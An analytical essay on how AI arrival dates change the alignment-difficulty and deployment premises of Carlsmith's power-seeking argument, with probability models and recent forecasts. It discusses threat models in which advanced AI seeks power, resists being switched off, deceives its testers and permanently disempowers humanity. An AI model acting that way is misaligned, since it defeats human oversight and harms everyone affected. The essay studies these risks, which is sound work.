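# How AI Timelines Change the Alignment and Deployment Premises of the Power-Seeking Argument

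## The argument and where the date enters it

The power-seeking argument gives reasons to think that advanced artificial intelligence could permanently take control of the future away from humans. Nick Bostrom and others had argued along these lines for years before the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote the version that people now cite most often. In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the argument into six premises, assigned each a probability and multiplied the probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad still treats this as a leading formulation in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), although he sets it out mainly to attack it.

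The premises rest on the idea that power is useful for almost any objective, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. An agent that can plan and understands its situation will usually pursue its objectives more successfully if it has more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch it off. Carlsmith contrasts the resulting danger with ordinary technological accidents. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but neither it nor a crashed plane actively resists the cleanup, whereas a capable agent with the wrong objectives might try to stop people from undoing the damage.

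Thorstad doubts that this idea is enough to support the argument. Power may help with many goals, but it does not follow that agents will pursue it to the point of disempowering everyone, since agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. If he is right, the later probabilities in the argument should be lower whatever the date, but his objection leaves open how they change as the date moves.

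### Which systems, and aligned in what sense

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model can represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans in this sense but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game.

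Carlsmith deliberately sets the capability bar lower than "superintelligence" or even "human-level AI" on many readings of those terms. A system can meet it by performing well enough on one set of tasks that confers power, and a collection of interacting programs can count as a single system. He accepts that some systems above the bar would pose little threat on their own.

Carlsmith counts behaviour as misaligned when it is unintended and results from problems with the system's objectives. It is like an employee cleverly stealing from the company, rather than trying to give a good presentation and failing. A system is *fully PS-aligned* ("PS" for power-seeking) if it never seeks power in misaligned ways on any input compatible with the laws of physics. It is *practically PS-aligned* if it never does so on any input it will receive once deployed.

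The argument uses the practical standard, which is the weaker of the two. It is also harder to pin down, because whether a system meets it depends on the system's objectives, its capabilities and the circumstances in which people use it. The same model might be practically PS-aligned under tight monitoring with no internet access, and fail to meet the standard a week later when someone else uses it. Developers can therefore meet the standard partly by controlling the circumstances of use, and the tools available for doing that, including other AI systems, will depend on the year.

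### Six premises and one product

In the table below, each probability in the third column is conditional on all the premises above it being true. The last column gives the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | In plain words | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability | By 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
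| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | Practically PS-aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Deployment | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do very great damage, say over $1 trillion in 2021 dollars. | 65% | 13.5% |
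| 5. Disempowerment | Such power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe: it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. | 95% | 5.1% |

The alignment-difficulty premise is a comparison, so it can be false in two ways. Aligned systems may be fairly easy to build, or they may be hard to build while misaligned ones look so bad in testing that nobody wants to deploy them. The deployment premise requires actual damage, about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina caused, and the disempowerment premise requires that damage to keep growing after people have seen it.

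Carlsmith treated the resulting 5% as a rough estimate. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit the premises, and using low and high figures for each premise gave him a range from about 0.1% to about 40%. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, chose his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, or about 4% after raising his figure for the deployment premise, which he thought was too low.

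In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. A change in his timelines alone could not have raised it that far. The last five probabilities multiply to 7.9%, so the total would stay below 8% even if he were certain that APS systems will arrive by 2070 and left his other estimates unchanged. He had explained the rise two months earlier in a talk, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, where he said he had become more worried "especially for premises two through five".

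When Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Carlsmith's report, the Alignment Newsletter listed his significantly shorter timelines as the first disagreement. Given the 7.9% ceiling, that disagreement would account for less than three percentage points if the date mattered only through the capability premise. It could account for much more only if an earlier date also raised the numbers further down the table.

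### What the conditions do

The probability of B *given* A is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that A is:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Rearranging this gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), and repeating the step gives the chain rule of probability. For six premises, the probability that all are true equals

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5).

The rule holds for any events, whether or not they are independent, because each factor is conditional on the earlier events.

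Carlsmith's figures show how much a premise's probability can depend on the conditions assumed. He gives alignment difficulty a probability of 40% assuming strong incentives to build APS systems, but 35% in an appendix that restates the argument with three premises and drops the one about incentives. He reasons that a misaligned system is less likely to look worth deploying without those incentives. He gives strong incentives a probability of 80%, so the 35% implies a probability of roughly 15% for alignment difficulty where incentives are weak (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%).

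Something similar may be true of the date.

### A deadline in place of a date

The capability premise sets a deadline. It is true if APS systems become feasible in 2030 and equally true if they become feasible in 2069. Everything after it is conditional on arrival *by* 2070, with no year specified, so the 40% for alignment difficulty has to be an average over all the years in which the systems might arrive. With T for the arrival date,

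P(3 | T ≤ 2070, 2) is the sum, over each year *t* up to 2070, of P(T = *t* | T ≤ 2070, 2) × P(3 | T = *t*, 2).

The 65% for deployment is an average too, but its weights are also conditional on the alignment-difficulty premise. If alignment is harder when the systems come early, the worlds where it proves hard are disproportionately early ones, so early worlds get more weight in the deployment average.

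Suppose, for example, that arrival before 2070 is as likely to be early as late, and that the date does not affect incentives, disempowerment or catastrophe. The following invented numbers then reproduce Carlsmith's averages exactly.

| | Early arrival | Late arrival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Deployment, given alignment difficulty | 70% | 50% | 65% |
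| Catastrophe, given arrival | 12.8% | 3.0% | 7.9% |

The deployment average is 65% rather than 60% because three quarters of the cases in which alignment is hard are early ones. Carlsmith encourages readers with different forecasts to substitute their own numbers for the capability premise. If a reader who becomes convinced that arrival will be early raises that premise from 65% to 100% and changes nothing else, the result is 7.9%. On the numbers in the table, it should be 12.8%, so the reader's estimate is 4.9 percentage points too low. A reader convinced of late arrival who made the same change would also get 7.9%, which is too high by the same amount, since the correct figure is 3.0%.

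Carlsmith's report doesn't establish that the numbers vary like this. His published figures are averages, so they would also fit if alignment difficulty were 40% and deployment 65% for every year, and they could fit if the probabilities changed in the opposite direction. Evidence that the probabilities depend on the date has to come from elsewhere.

Carlsmith's comments on the alignment-difficulty premise hint at his own view. He says that fully PS-aligned systems will probably be very hard to create, and adds in a parenthesis that "50 years is a long time to make progress in this respect". Fifty years was roughly the time from 2021 to the deadline. The research window, meaning the time available for alignment research before the systems arrive, is that long only if they arrive at the very end of the period. For arrival in 2035, the window is fourteen years. The remark is about full alignment,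 and the premise requires only practical alignment, but he frames the practical question in terms of time too. He thinks it possible that removing many tendencies towards misaligned power-seeking won't be "that hard" by the time anyone can build APS systems. That depends on how far alignment research has progressed when the capability problem is solved.

Elsewhere he says that the main arguments do not require the systems to appear within any particular period, and that he chose 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether the claims are true. There is no contradiction, because the reasons for expecting trouble could apply in 2030 or in 2100, even if more time could reduce how much trouble to expect. Those reasons are that training rewards imperfect stand-ins for what people want, that nobody understands the resulting systems well, and that a strategic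 system might deceive its testers. Carlsmith does allow that timelines affect how much we can learn about future risks from present-day systems. If APS systems arrive soon, they will probably resemble the systems researchers can already study, and this need not change the risk in the same direction as the loss of research time.

The deadline also creates an artifact that is easy to mistake for a real effect of arrival dates. Carlsmith's "by 2070" applies to every premise, so the damage and the disempowerment must also happen by then. Systems that arrive in 2030 have forty years to cause a catastrophe that counts, while systems that arrive in 2068 have two. This difference alone makes the later premises more probable for early arrivals, even if researchers and developers behave identically in both cases. When Carlsmith says that a later date would raise his numbers, he means a later deadline,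 which leaves more time for a catastrophe, and not a later arrival under the same deadline, which leaves less. Comparisons of arrival dates should allow the same number of years after each arrival, or drop the deadline once the systems exist.

### The claim, in a weak and a strong reading

The claim examined here has two parts. The first is that an early arrival date leaves less time for alignment research, which makes the alignment-difficulty premise more likely to be true. The second is that it increases competitive pressure, which leads developers to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back.

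The first half belongs fairly clearly to one premise, but the second could fall under two. The alignment-difficulty premise includes the words "attractive to deploy", and Carlsmith mentions "dysfunctional competitive dynamics" in his comments on it. He returns to competition under the deployment premise, where he expects less responsible actors to start using risky systems and the rest to feel pressure to follow. His fuller analysis of deployment decisions treats competition as one factor among several. An estimate of extra competitive pressure can therefore enter the calculation twice. This is double counting unless the second entry covers only the uncertainty that remains once we assume that misaligned systems look attractive to deploy.

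Timing may also affect the deployment premise for reasons that have little to do with competition. Carlsmith leaves a 35% chance that the premise is false, and one of his main reasons is that he expects warning shots, meaning visible but limited failures that show the danger before a catastrophic one. People need time to respond to warning shots, and they might have less of it if systems arrive early. An early arrival would not necessarily shorten that time, because systems could still improve slowly afterwards.

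If the claim is true, how far it undermines Carlsmith's calculation depends on how strongly we read it. On a weak reading, the later probabilities depend on the date, so anyone who changes the date must estimate them again. On a strong reading, the premises depend on each other so closely that they cannot have separate probabilities, so multiplying them is a mistake.

The strong reading is wrong as a point about probability. The chain rule holds however tightly the premises depend on one another, and Carlsmith states each premise as conditional on those before it. The objection would apply to someone who multiplied *unconditional* probabilities. Thorstad restates the premises in unconditional form, as he says in a footnote. This causes no error because he attaches no numbers to them, but a reader who added numbers and multiplied them would be assuming independence. Carlsmith's figures give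 an idea of the size of the error. Given that APS systems are feasible, he puts the chance of strong incentives at 80%, and the chance that alignment is much harder, given those incentives, at 40%, so the chance of both is 32%. Replacing the 40% with the 35% from his appendix, which does not assume the incentives, gives 28%.

A better objection, close to the strong reading, is that the person making the estimates might assume a different timeline for each premise. They might think of the 2030s when judging whether APS systems are feasible, of fifty years of steady research when judging alignment, and of a frantic race when judging deployment. Each probability could be sensible for the timeline assumed, but the product would not describe any possible future. Carlsmith recognises the general difficulty and lists failure to imagine earlier premises as true among the biases of multi-step estimates.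 This is a reason to state the date in each condition, but the probabilities can still be multiplied.

On the remaining, weak reading, the method is sound, and the open question is whether its inputs are right. To answer it, we need the probability that alignment is difficult if advanced AI arrives in, say, 2030, and the probability if it arrives in 2060. We also need the same pair of probabilities for deployment. Carlsmith's report gives neither pair.

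## Choosing the milestone and stating its date as a range

A pair of probabilities for 2030 and 2060 means little unless we specify the milestone, and small changes in its description can change a forecast a lot. Carlsmith cites figures from 2017 in which AI experts estimated the chance that, by 2066, unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median estimate was above 30% or above 50%, depending on how the survey phrased the question. For "full automation of labor," which sounds almost the same, the median for that year was 3% or 10%.

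Three milestones matter most here. The lowest is APS systems, and the next is fully automated AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, call their version of this second milestone the Superhuman AI Researcher. It is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers with no AI. The third milestone is superintelligence, which the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

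One forecaster can give quite different dates for these milestones, so "AI arrives in 2027" and "AI arrives in 2029" could describe the same forecast. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, of the same group, had a median of November 2027 for the automation of coding. His median for the automation of all AI research was the end of 2028, as he explained in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. Superintelligence would come later still. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) stretched their old scenario to fit the slower progress they had measured, which put coding automation in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029.

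### How far current systems meet the APS threshold

Of the tasks on Carlsmith's list, persuasion comes closest to a clear case of AI outperforming the best humans. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is close to the comparison Carlsmith asks for, though a political campaign involves more than changing minds in conversation.

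For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models broke through its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Nobody had planted a way in, and both models did original security research to find one. But the network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The models did expert-level work, but the result doesn't settle whether they would beat the best human hackers against a defended target.

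Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that models usually match or beat skilled humans on coding and optimisation tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). This doesn't show that models match the best humans, or that they match skilled humans in other kinds of engineering.

AI's record in research is more mixed. In November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), called the two big open problems in optimisation. AI is weaker where answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

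There is less evidence on strategy. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) repeats a startup founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes the story, but forecasting is only one part of strategy.

APS systems also need agentic planning and strategic awareness. A model that finishes a day's programming work on its own is plainly planning. By Carlsmith's rough test, a system is strategically aware if it can say, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off, and if it uses that knowledge when it plans. Current models can answer the question, but it is harder to establish whether they use that knowledge in their plans.

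So AI has met at least part of the threshold, and the deadline is still 44 years away. The capability premise now seems to deserve a probability close to 100%, which makes it less useful because almost all the uncertainty is now in the later premises. Carlsmith set the bar low on purpose, but in a footnote he gave the sharper threshold he preferred, which AI has not reached: machines that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers.

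We should therefore estimate the date of a stronger milestone, and the later premises have to refer to the same milestone. If we estimate when AI research will be fully automated, the alignment-difficulty premise has to be about aligning systems that can do all AI research. Carlsmith gave his 40% for a less demanding milestone, so we can't assume it still applies.

### From a deadline to a distribution

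Let F(*t*) be the probability that the milestone arrives by the end of year *t*. The probability that it arrives after year *a* but no later than year *b* is F(*b*) − F(*a*). Carlsmith's estimate gives only one point, F(2070) = 65%, and many curves pass through it. The table shows two, counting from the end of 2021. One spreads the 65% evenly over the years through 2070. The other assumes a constant 2.1% chance of arrival each year if the milestone hasn't already arrived.

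| Period | Same share for every year | Constant 2.1% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2030 | 11.9% | 17.5% |
| 2031–2040 | 13.3% | 15.9% |
| 2041–2050 | 13.3% | 12.8% |
| 2051–2060 | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| 2061–2070 | 13.3% | 8.4% |
| After 2070, or never | 35% | 35% |

If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, we remove the probability assigned to the years that have passed and divide what remains by 1 − F(2026). The 65% falls to about 63% on the first curve and 61% on the second, so the passage of five years alone changes little. What researchers learned about AI in those years matters far more, so a current forecast should replace both curves.

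Such forecasts often come as percentiles, which convert easily into probabilities for ranges of dates: a 10% chance of arrival before the 10th percentile, 40% between the 10th and the 50th, 40% between the 50th and the 90th, and 10% after that. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave these dates in August for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

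| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Halstead's and Lifland's medians are a year apart, but their 90th percentiles are more than twenty years apart. Lifland's median implies a research window of about three and a half years, but Lifland also gave a 10% chance to a window of less than one year and a 10% chance to one of more than 44. If the risk depends on the length of the window, we need to estimate the risk for each of these windows and weight it by the window's probability, which we can't do from the median alone.

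### What time horizons measure

Much current forecasting starts from METR's time horizons. METR records how long skilled humans take on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For public models, this was about an hour in March 2025. The journalist Hamza Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that by November 2026 recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

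The trend is more robust than the individual figures. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, horizons grow by that factor in only about four months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

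In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) questions whether equal multiples of the time horizon mean equal progress. For AI, tasks that take humans two minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the two-to-thirty-minute range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human task time, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the part that matters now.

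A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to automate AI research, or even coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the 80%-reliability horizon he required for the automated coder from three years to one. By August the group was unsure that any finite horizon would be enough.

They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 needed for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, these estimates put the automated coder in May 2028. The required uplift is clearer than the required time horizon, but the present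 uplift is partly guesswork, since much of the evidence comes from surveys of AI companies' staff.

### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply in November. Lifland and colleagues all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They see a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecast for the AI researcher assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. That assumption suits a premise about feasibility, but it makes the date earlier than in an unconditional forecast.

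Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The group's methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use data from the same company.

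Three months earlier, an acceleration this large by November had less than a 4% chance even under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three. This is a good reason to take the new evidence seriously, and also a reason to make the new range wider than the model's, since the old range was evidently too narrow.

Two founders of Google DeepMind give dates for more general milestones. Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, Digg (2026) reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He means a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is broader than the APS bar but doesn't require beating the best humans at anything. Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years, The Free Press Journal (2026) reported in *'It's Soon'*. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities,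 and has suggested testing whether one trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. The two forecasts are compatible because Hassabis sets a much higher bar. Neither gives a date for superintelligence.

Both men help run a company that sells AI, which is a reason for some suspicion. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, though only slightly. Superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected too little. Still, accuracy on near-term predictions over 18 months is only weak evidence about who is right on the last steps to general intelligence.

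Lifland's August distribution gives the longest timeline of the dated forecasts here, with half its probability after January 2030. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) gives a reason to take the later half seriously. Naam compared estimates based on METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work grew at the same rate as METR's trend, a factor of 33 would mean a lag of about 18 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly than the extrapolations, so the lag would keep increasing if that continued. A growing lag would delay the automation of research, which involves many messy tasks. However, it is harder to reconcile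 with METR's estimate that AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress so much.

### Two windows

A forecast of when AI will be able to do AI research without people leaves open how long superintelligence will take to follow. Alignment researchers could use two windows, the first from now until that milestone and the second from then until superintelligence. In the second, they would have far more AI labour to help them but perhaps very little time.

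Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the two separately. The news from Anthropic persuaded him strongly that the first window is shorter than he had thought, but only moderately that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. For that to happen, better AI must supply more research labour, the labour must increase total research effort, and the effort must produce better AI. These effects must also be strong enough that each round goes faster than the last. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments already blocks the second step, though the shortage could still block it later.

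Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why the second window could still be very short. Training compute also drives progress, so doubling the overall pace through software requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If experiments and researchers' labour contribute equally to better algorithms, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so her rough estimate is a tenfold speedup. If AI already speeds up researchers that much and the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The estimate is sensitive to how much experiments matter relative to labour, because the more they matter, the less AI researchers can achieve through labour alone.

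The original *AI 2027* scenario put one year between automated coding and superintelligence, and the rescaled version put about a year and a half. Governments could also deliberately lengthen this second window, as in the group's later proposal *AI 2040*, which delays superintelligence until 2040.

The two windows probably lengthen together. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and predicts a slower takeoff in the later ones. If improvements in AI are hard to find, progress takes longer both before and after automation. Early automation is also more likely to set off improvements in software, which can spread quickly, while growth after later automation may depend more on building chip factories. Someone who moves the first milestone from 2027 to 2045 should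 therefore lengthen the second window too, and judge the later premises for each pair of dates.

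## Estimating alignment difficulty for each date

An arrival date of 2030 rather than 2050 can change the alignment-difficulty premise only through what people and their AI tools know by then about training APS systems to have the right objectives and detecting when training has failed. The date has no direct effect on how hard it is to build an aligned system, or a misaligned one that still looks worth deploying.

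More knowledge usually makes the alignment premise less likely to be true, because aligned systems become easier to build and better tests make misaligned ones less attractive to deploy. But some discoveries have the opposite effect, such as a technique that removes the signs of misalignment without fixing it, which makes misaligned systems more attractive to deploy. A longer research window therefore helps only if researchers learn to prevent or detect misalignment rather than hide it.

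How much the date matters also depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), uses a graph by the researcher Chris Olah that spreads probability over different levels of difficulty. If ordinary training is enough to achieve alignment, developers will have aligned systems whatever the date, and if even a century of research would be too little, they won't have them on any date we are considering. Suppose someone gives the easy case 50% and the hopeless case 30%. Only the remaining 20% depends on the date, so their probability that alignment is unsolved when the systems arrive must be between 30% and 50%.

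Someone who thinks the nature of the problem determines how difficult alignment is should therefore give nearly the same estimate for 2030 and 2060, whether high or low. Thinking that alignment requires the same amount of work on every date doesn't justify this, because researchers may finish that work by 2060 but not by 2030.

### A model of research effort

A simple model makes this concrete. Let one unit be the alignment research that the whole field does this year, and suppose that yearly effort grows by 20%. A window of *n* years then yields

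1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + … + 1.2ⁿ⁻¹ = (1.2ⁿ − 1) / 0.2

units. That is 3.6 units for three years, 26 for ten and 472 for twenty-five.

The effort required is unknown, so suppose it is log-uniform between 1 and 10,000 units. Each tenfold range is then equally likely, with a 25% chance that the problem takes between 1 and 10 units, 25% that it takes between 10 and 100, and so on. If the field supplies E units, the chance that this is too little is 1 − log₁₀(E)/4. That chance is 86% for a three-year window, 65% for ten years and 33% for twenty-five.

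So there is a 14% chance that three years are enough and a 33% chance that twenty-five are not. In the remaining 53% of cases, whether researchers finish depends on the date. The range from 1 to 10,000 is invented, and a different one would change all these figures. A reader who is sure that the answer lies between 1,000 and 10,000 units would put the chance that researchers don't finish at 100% for all three windows.

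The growth rate is less arbitrary, because Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, from which many safety researchers come, has grown by 10–25% a year. With 10% growth the three figures become 87%, 70% and 50%, and with 25% growth, 85%, 62% and 24%. The faster rate barely changes the risk in the short window, because growth has little time to compound, but it roughly halves the risk in the long one.

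Sustaining 20% annual growth for that long would be an achievement, because in the last year of a twenty-five-year window the field would be about 79 times its present size. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100–200 full-time people work on taking models apart to see how they function. To grow at the same rate as the field, that branch alone would need roughly 8,000 to 16,000 people. Forethought acknowledges that communities can also lose their money, their direction or their members' interest.

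Money can't easily make up for a lack of time. Forethought expects that if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, the field will lack skilled people rather than funds, because nobody can train researchers and start new organisations quickly enough to spend tens of billions of dollars well.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

The model treats 26 units of effort the same whether researchers supply them over ten years or in one. Nate Soares thinks this is badly wrong. In his toy example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of them, working in parallel for five years at a time. The other 100 go to four problems that each take one person 25 consecutive years. If advanced AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward to 24 is fatal, even if the field gets all 900 shareable years done in exchange.

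Soares believes that the work of forming new concepts is like this. Einstein spent years rethinking physics to arrive at general relativity, and a thousand physicists could not have done it in a week. He accepts that many people can share the work of observing how models behave. He also finds that talented newcomers usually start their own research direction rather than speed up an existing one. If every direction took exactly thirty years to succeed, adding more would not make the first success come sooner.

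This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that each direction takes *exactly* thirty years. If each direction instead has the same chance of success every year, with an average wait of thirty years, and the directions are independent, then the average wait for the first success among *n* directions is 30/*n* years. Ten directions cut it to three years. Soares can answer that deep work has a minimum length. If each direction needs ten years before success is possible and then another twenty on average, the first success takes 10 + 20/*n* years on average. That is twelve years for ten directions and still more than ten for a hundred.

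So it matters whether such a minimum exists and whether alignment needs work of that kind. Engineers can often divide their work, and they sometimes build things that function before anyone has a good theory of them. Soares would reply that this is possible only after someone has turned a confused question into a well-specified one. His point is strong for full PS-alignment but weaker for the practical standard in Carlsmith's premise, which developers might meet with a collection of imperfect techniques that work on their current system.

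If we are unsure about the minimum, we can add it to the model as a 50% chance that alignment requires fifteen years of sequential work as well as the total effort. The chance of failure then rises from 86% to 93% for a three-year window and from 65% to 82% for a ten-year window, but stays at 33% for twenty-five years. The increase is largest for the ten-year window because both shorter windows fall below the minimum, and the ten-year window had a much higher chance of success without it.

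### Studying systems like the ones that matter

An hour of alignment research may be more useful when done on more capable models, since they more closely resemble the dangerous ones. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a written exchange with Soares, Carlsmith expects researchers to have years to work with systems close enough to APS systems to provide useful evidence about the real problem. He also expects gradually improving AI tools to help. On his view, the years just before APS systems arrive are much more valuable for alignment research than earlier years.

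The date still matters even in the extreme case where only the last three years before the milestone count, because a later date means more researchers in those years. They supply 3.6 units in the short window, 13 in the ten-year window and 201 in the twenty-five-year window. The chances of failure are then 86%, 72% and 42%, so the gap between the shortest and longest windows falls from 53 percentage points to 44.

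Expectations about the near future also affect which research gets done. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, used to focus on a long-term plan to understand neural networks completely, but it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Lindsey's reasons are mostly about present needs, such as investigating misbehaviour by current models. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering (Smith et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). These changes make sense if the window is short. But if it is long and Soares is right about sequential work, the two teams will have spent some of those years on shorter-term projects.

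### Adding AI labour

So far, people have done all the research. Now suppose that AI systems add a fixed amount of alignment research just before the milestone.

| AI labour added | 3-year window | 10-year window | 25-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 65% | 33% |
| 10 units | 72% | 61% | 33% |
| 100 units | 50% | 47% | 31% |
| 1,000 units | 25% | 25% | 21% |

With 1,000 units of AI work, the date hardly matters, because adding 3.6 or even 472 units of human work makes little difference to the total. Anyone who expects this much useful AI labour on every date should therefore give the alignment-difficulty premise a fairly low probability, roughly the same for 2030 and 2050. With 100 units of AI work, the gap between the shortest and longest windows is still 19 points.

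The bottom row requires trustworthy AI labour and enough time to use it. A thousand units is a thousand times the work the whole field does this year. AI systems have to do alignment research a thousand times as fast as today's field if superintelligence follows a year after AI research becomes fully automated, and four thousand times as fast if it follows after three months.

The amount of work AI systems do is also unlikely to be the same for every date. A later milestone may be followed by slower progress after automation, which would give AI systems more time to do the work. If they completed 100 units in the three-year case and 1,000 in the twenty-five-year case, the probabilities would be 50% and 21%, so they would again depend on the date.

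A large total of AI labour also doesn't help with sequential work unless AI can do the steps faster. Suppose we keep the 50% chance that alignment takes fifteen consecutive years, and assume that AI can't shorten them. With 1,000 units of AI labour, the chance of failure is then 62% for timelines of three and ten years, and 21% for twenty-five.

### How much of the research AI can do

Jaffe and Sherburn's (2026) benchmark *TasteVal* provides direct evidence on whether AI can run a sequence of experiments more quickly than people. Models chose and interpreted experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt on each task was the baseline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline (95% confidence interval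 1.15 to 4.37). A run with Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as one with an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

Each run used one graphics processor and carried out one experiment at a time. The 2.3 therefore measures how much sooner the model reached a given result, so AI can shorten at least some sequential work. This only partly answers Soares, because Soares's examples concern new concepts. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label 540 of the AI systems' final submissions and found none with an invented component. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may not have called for invention.

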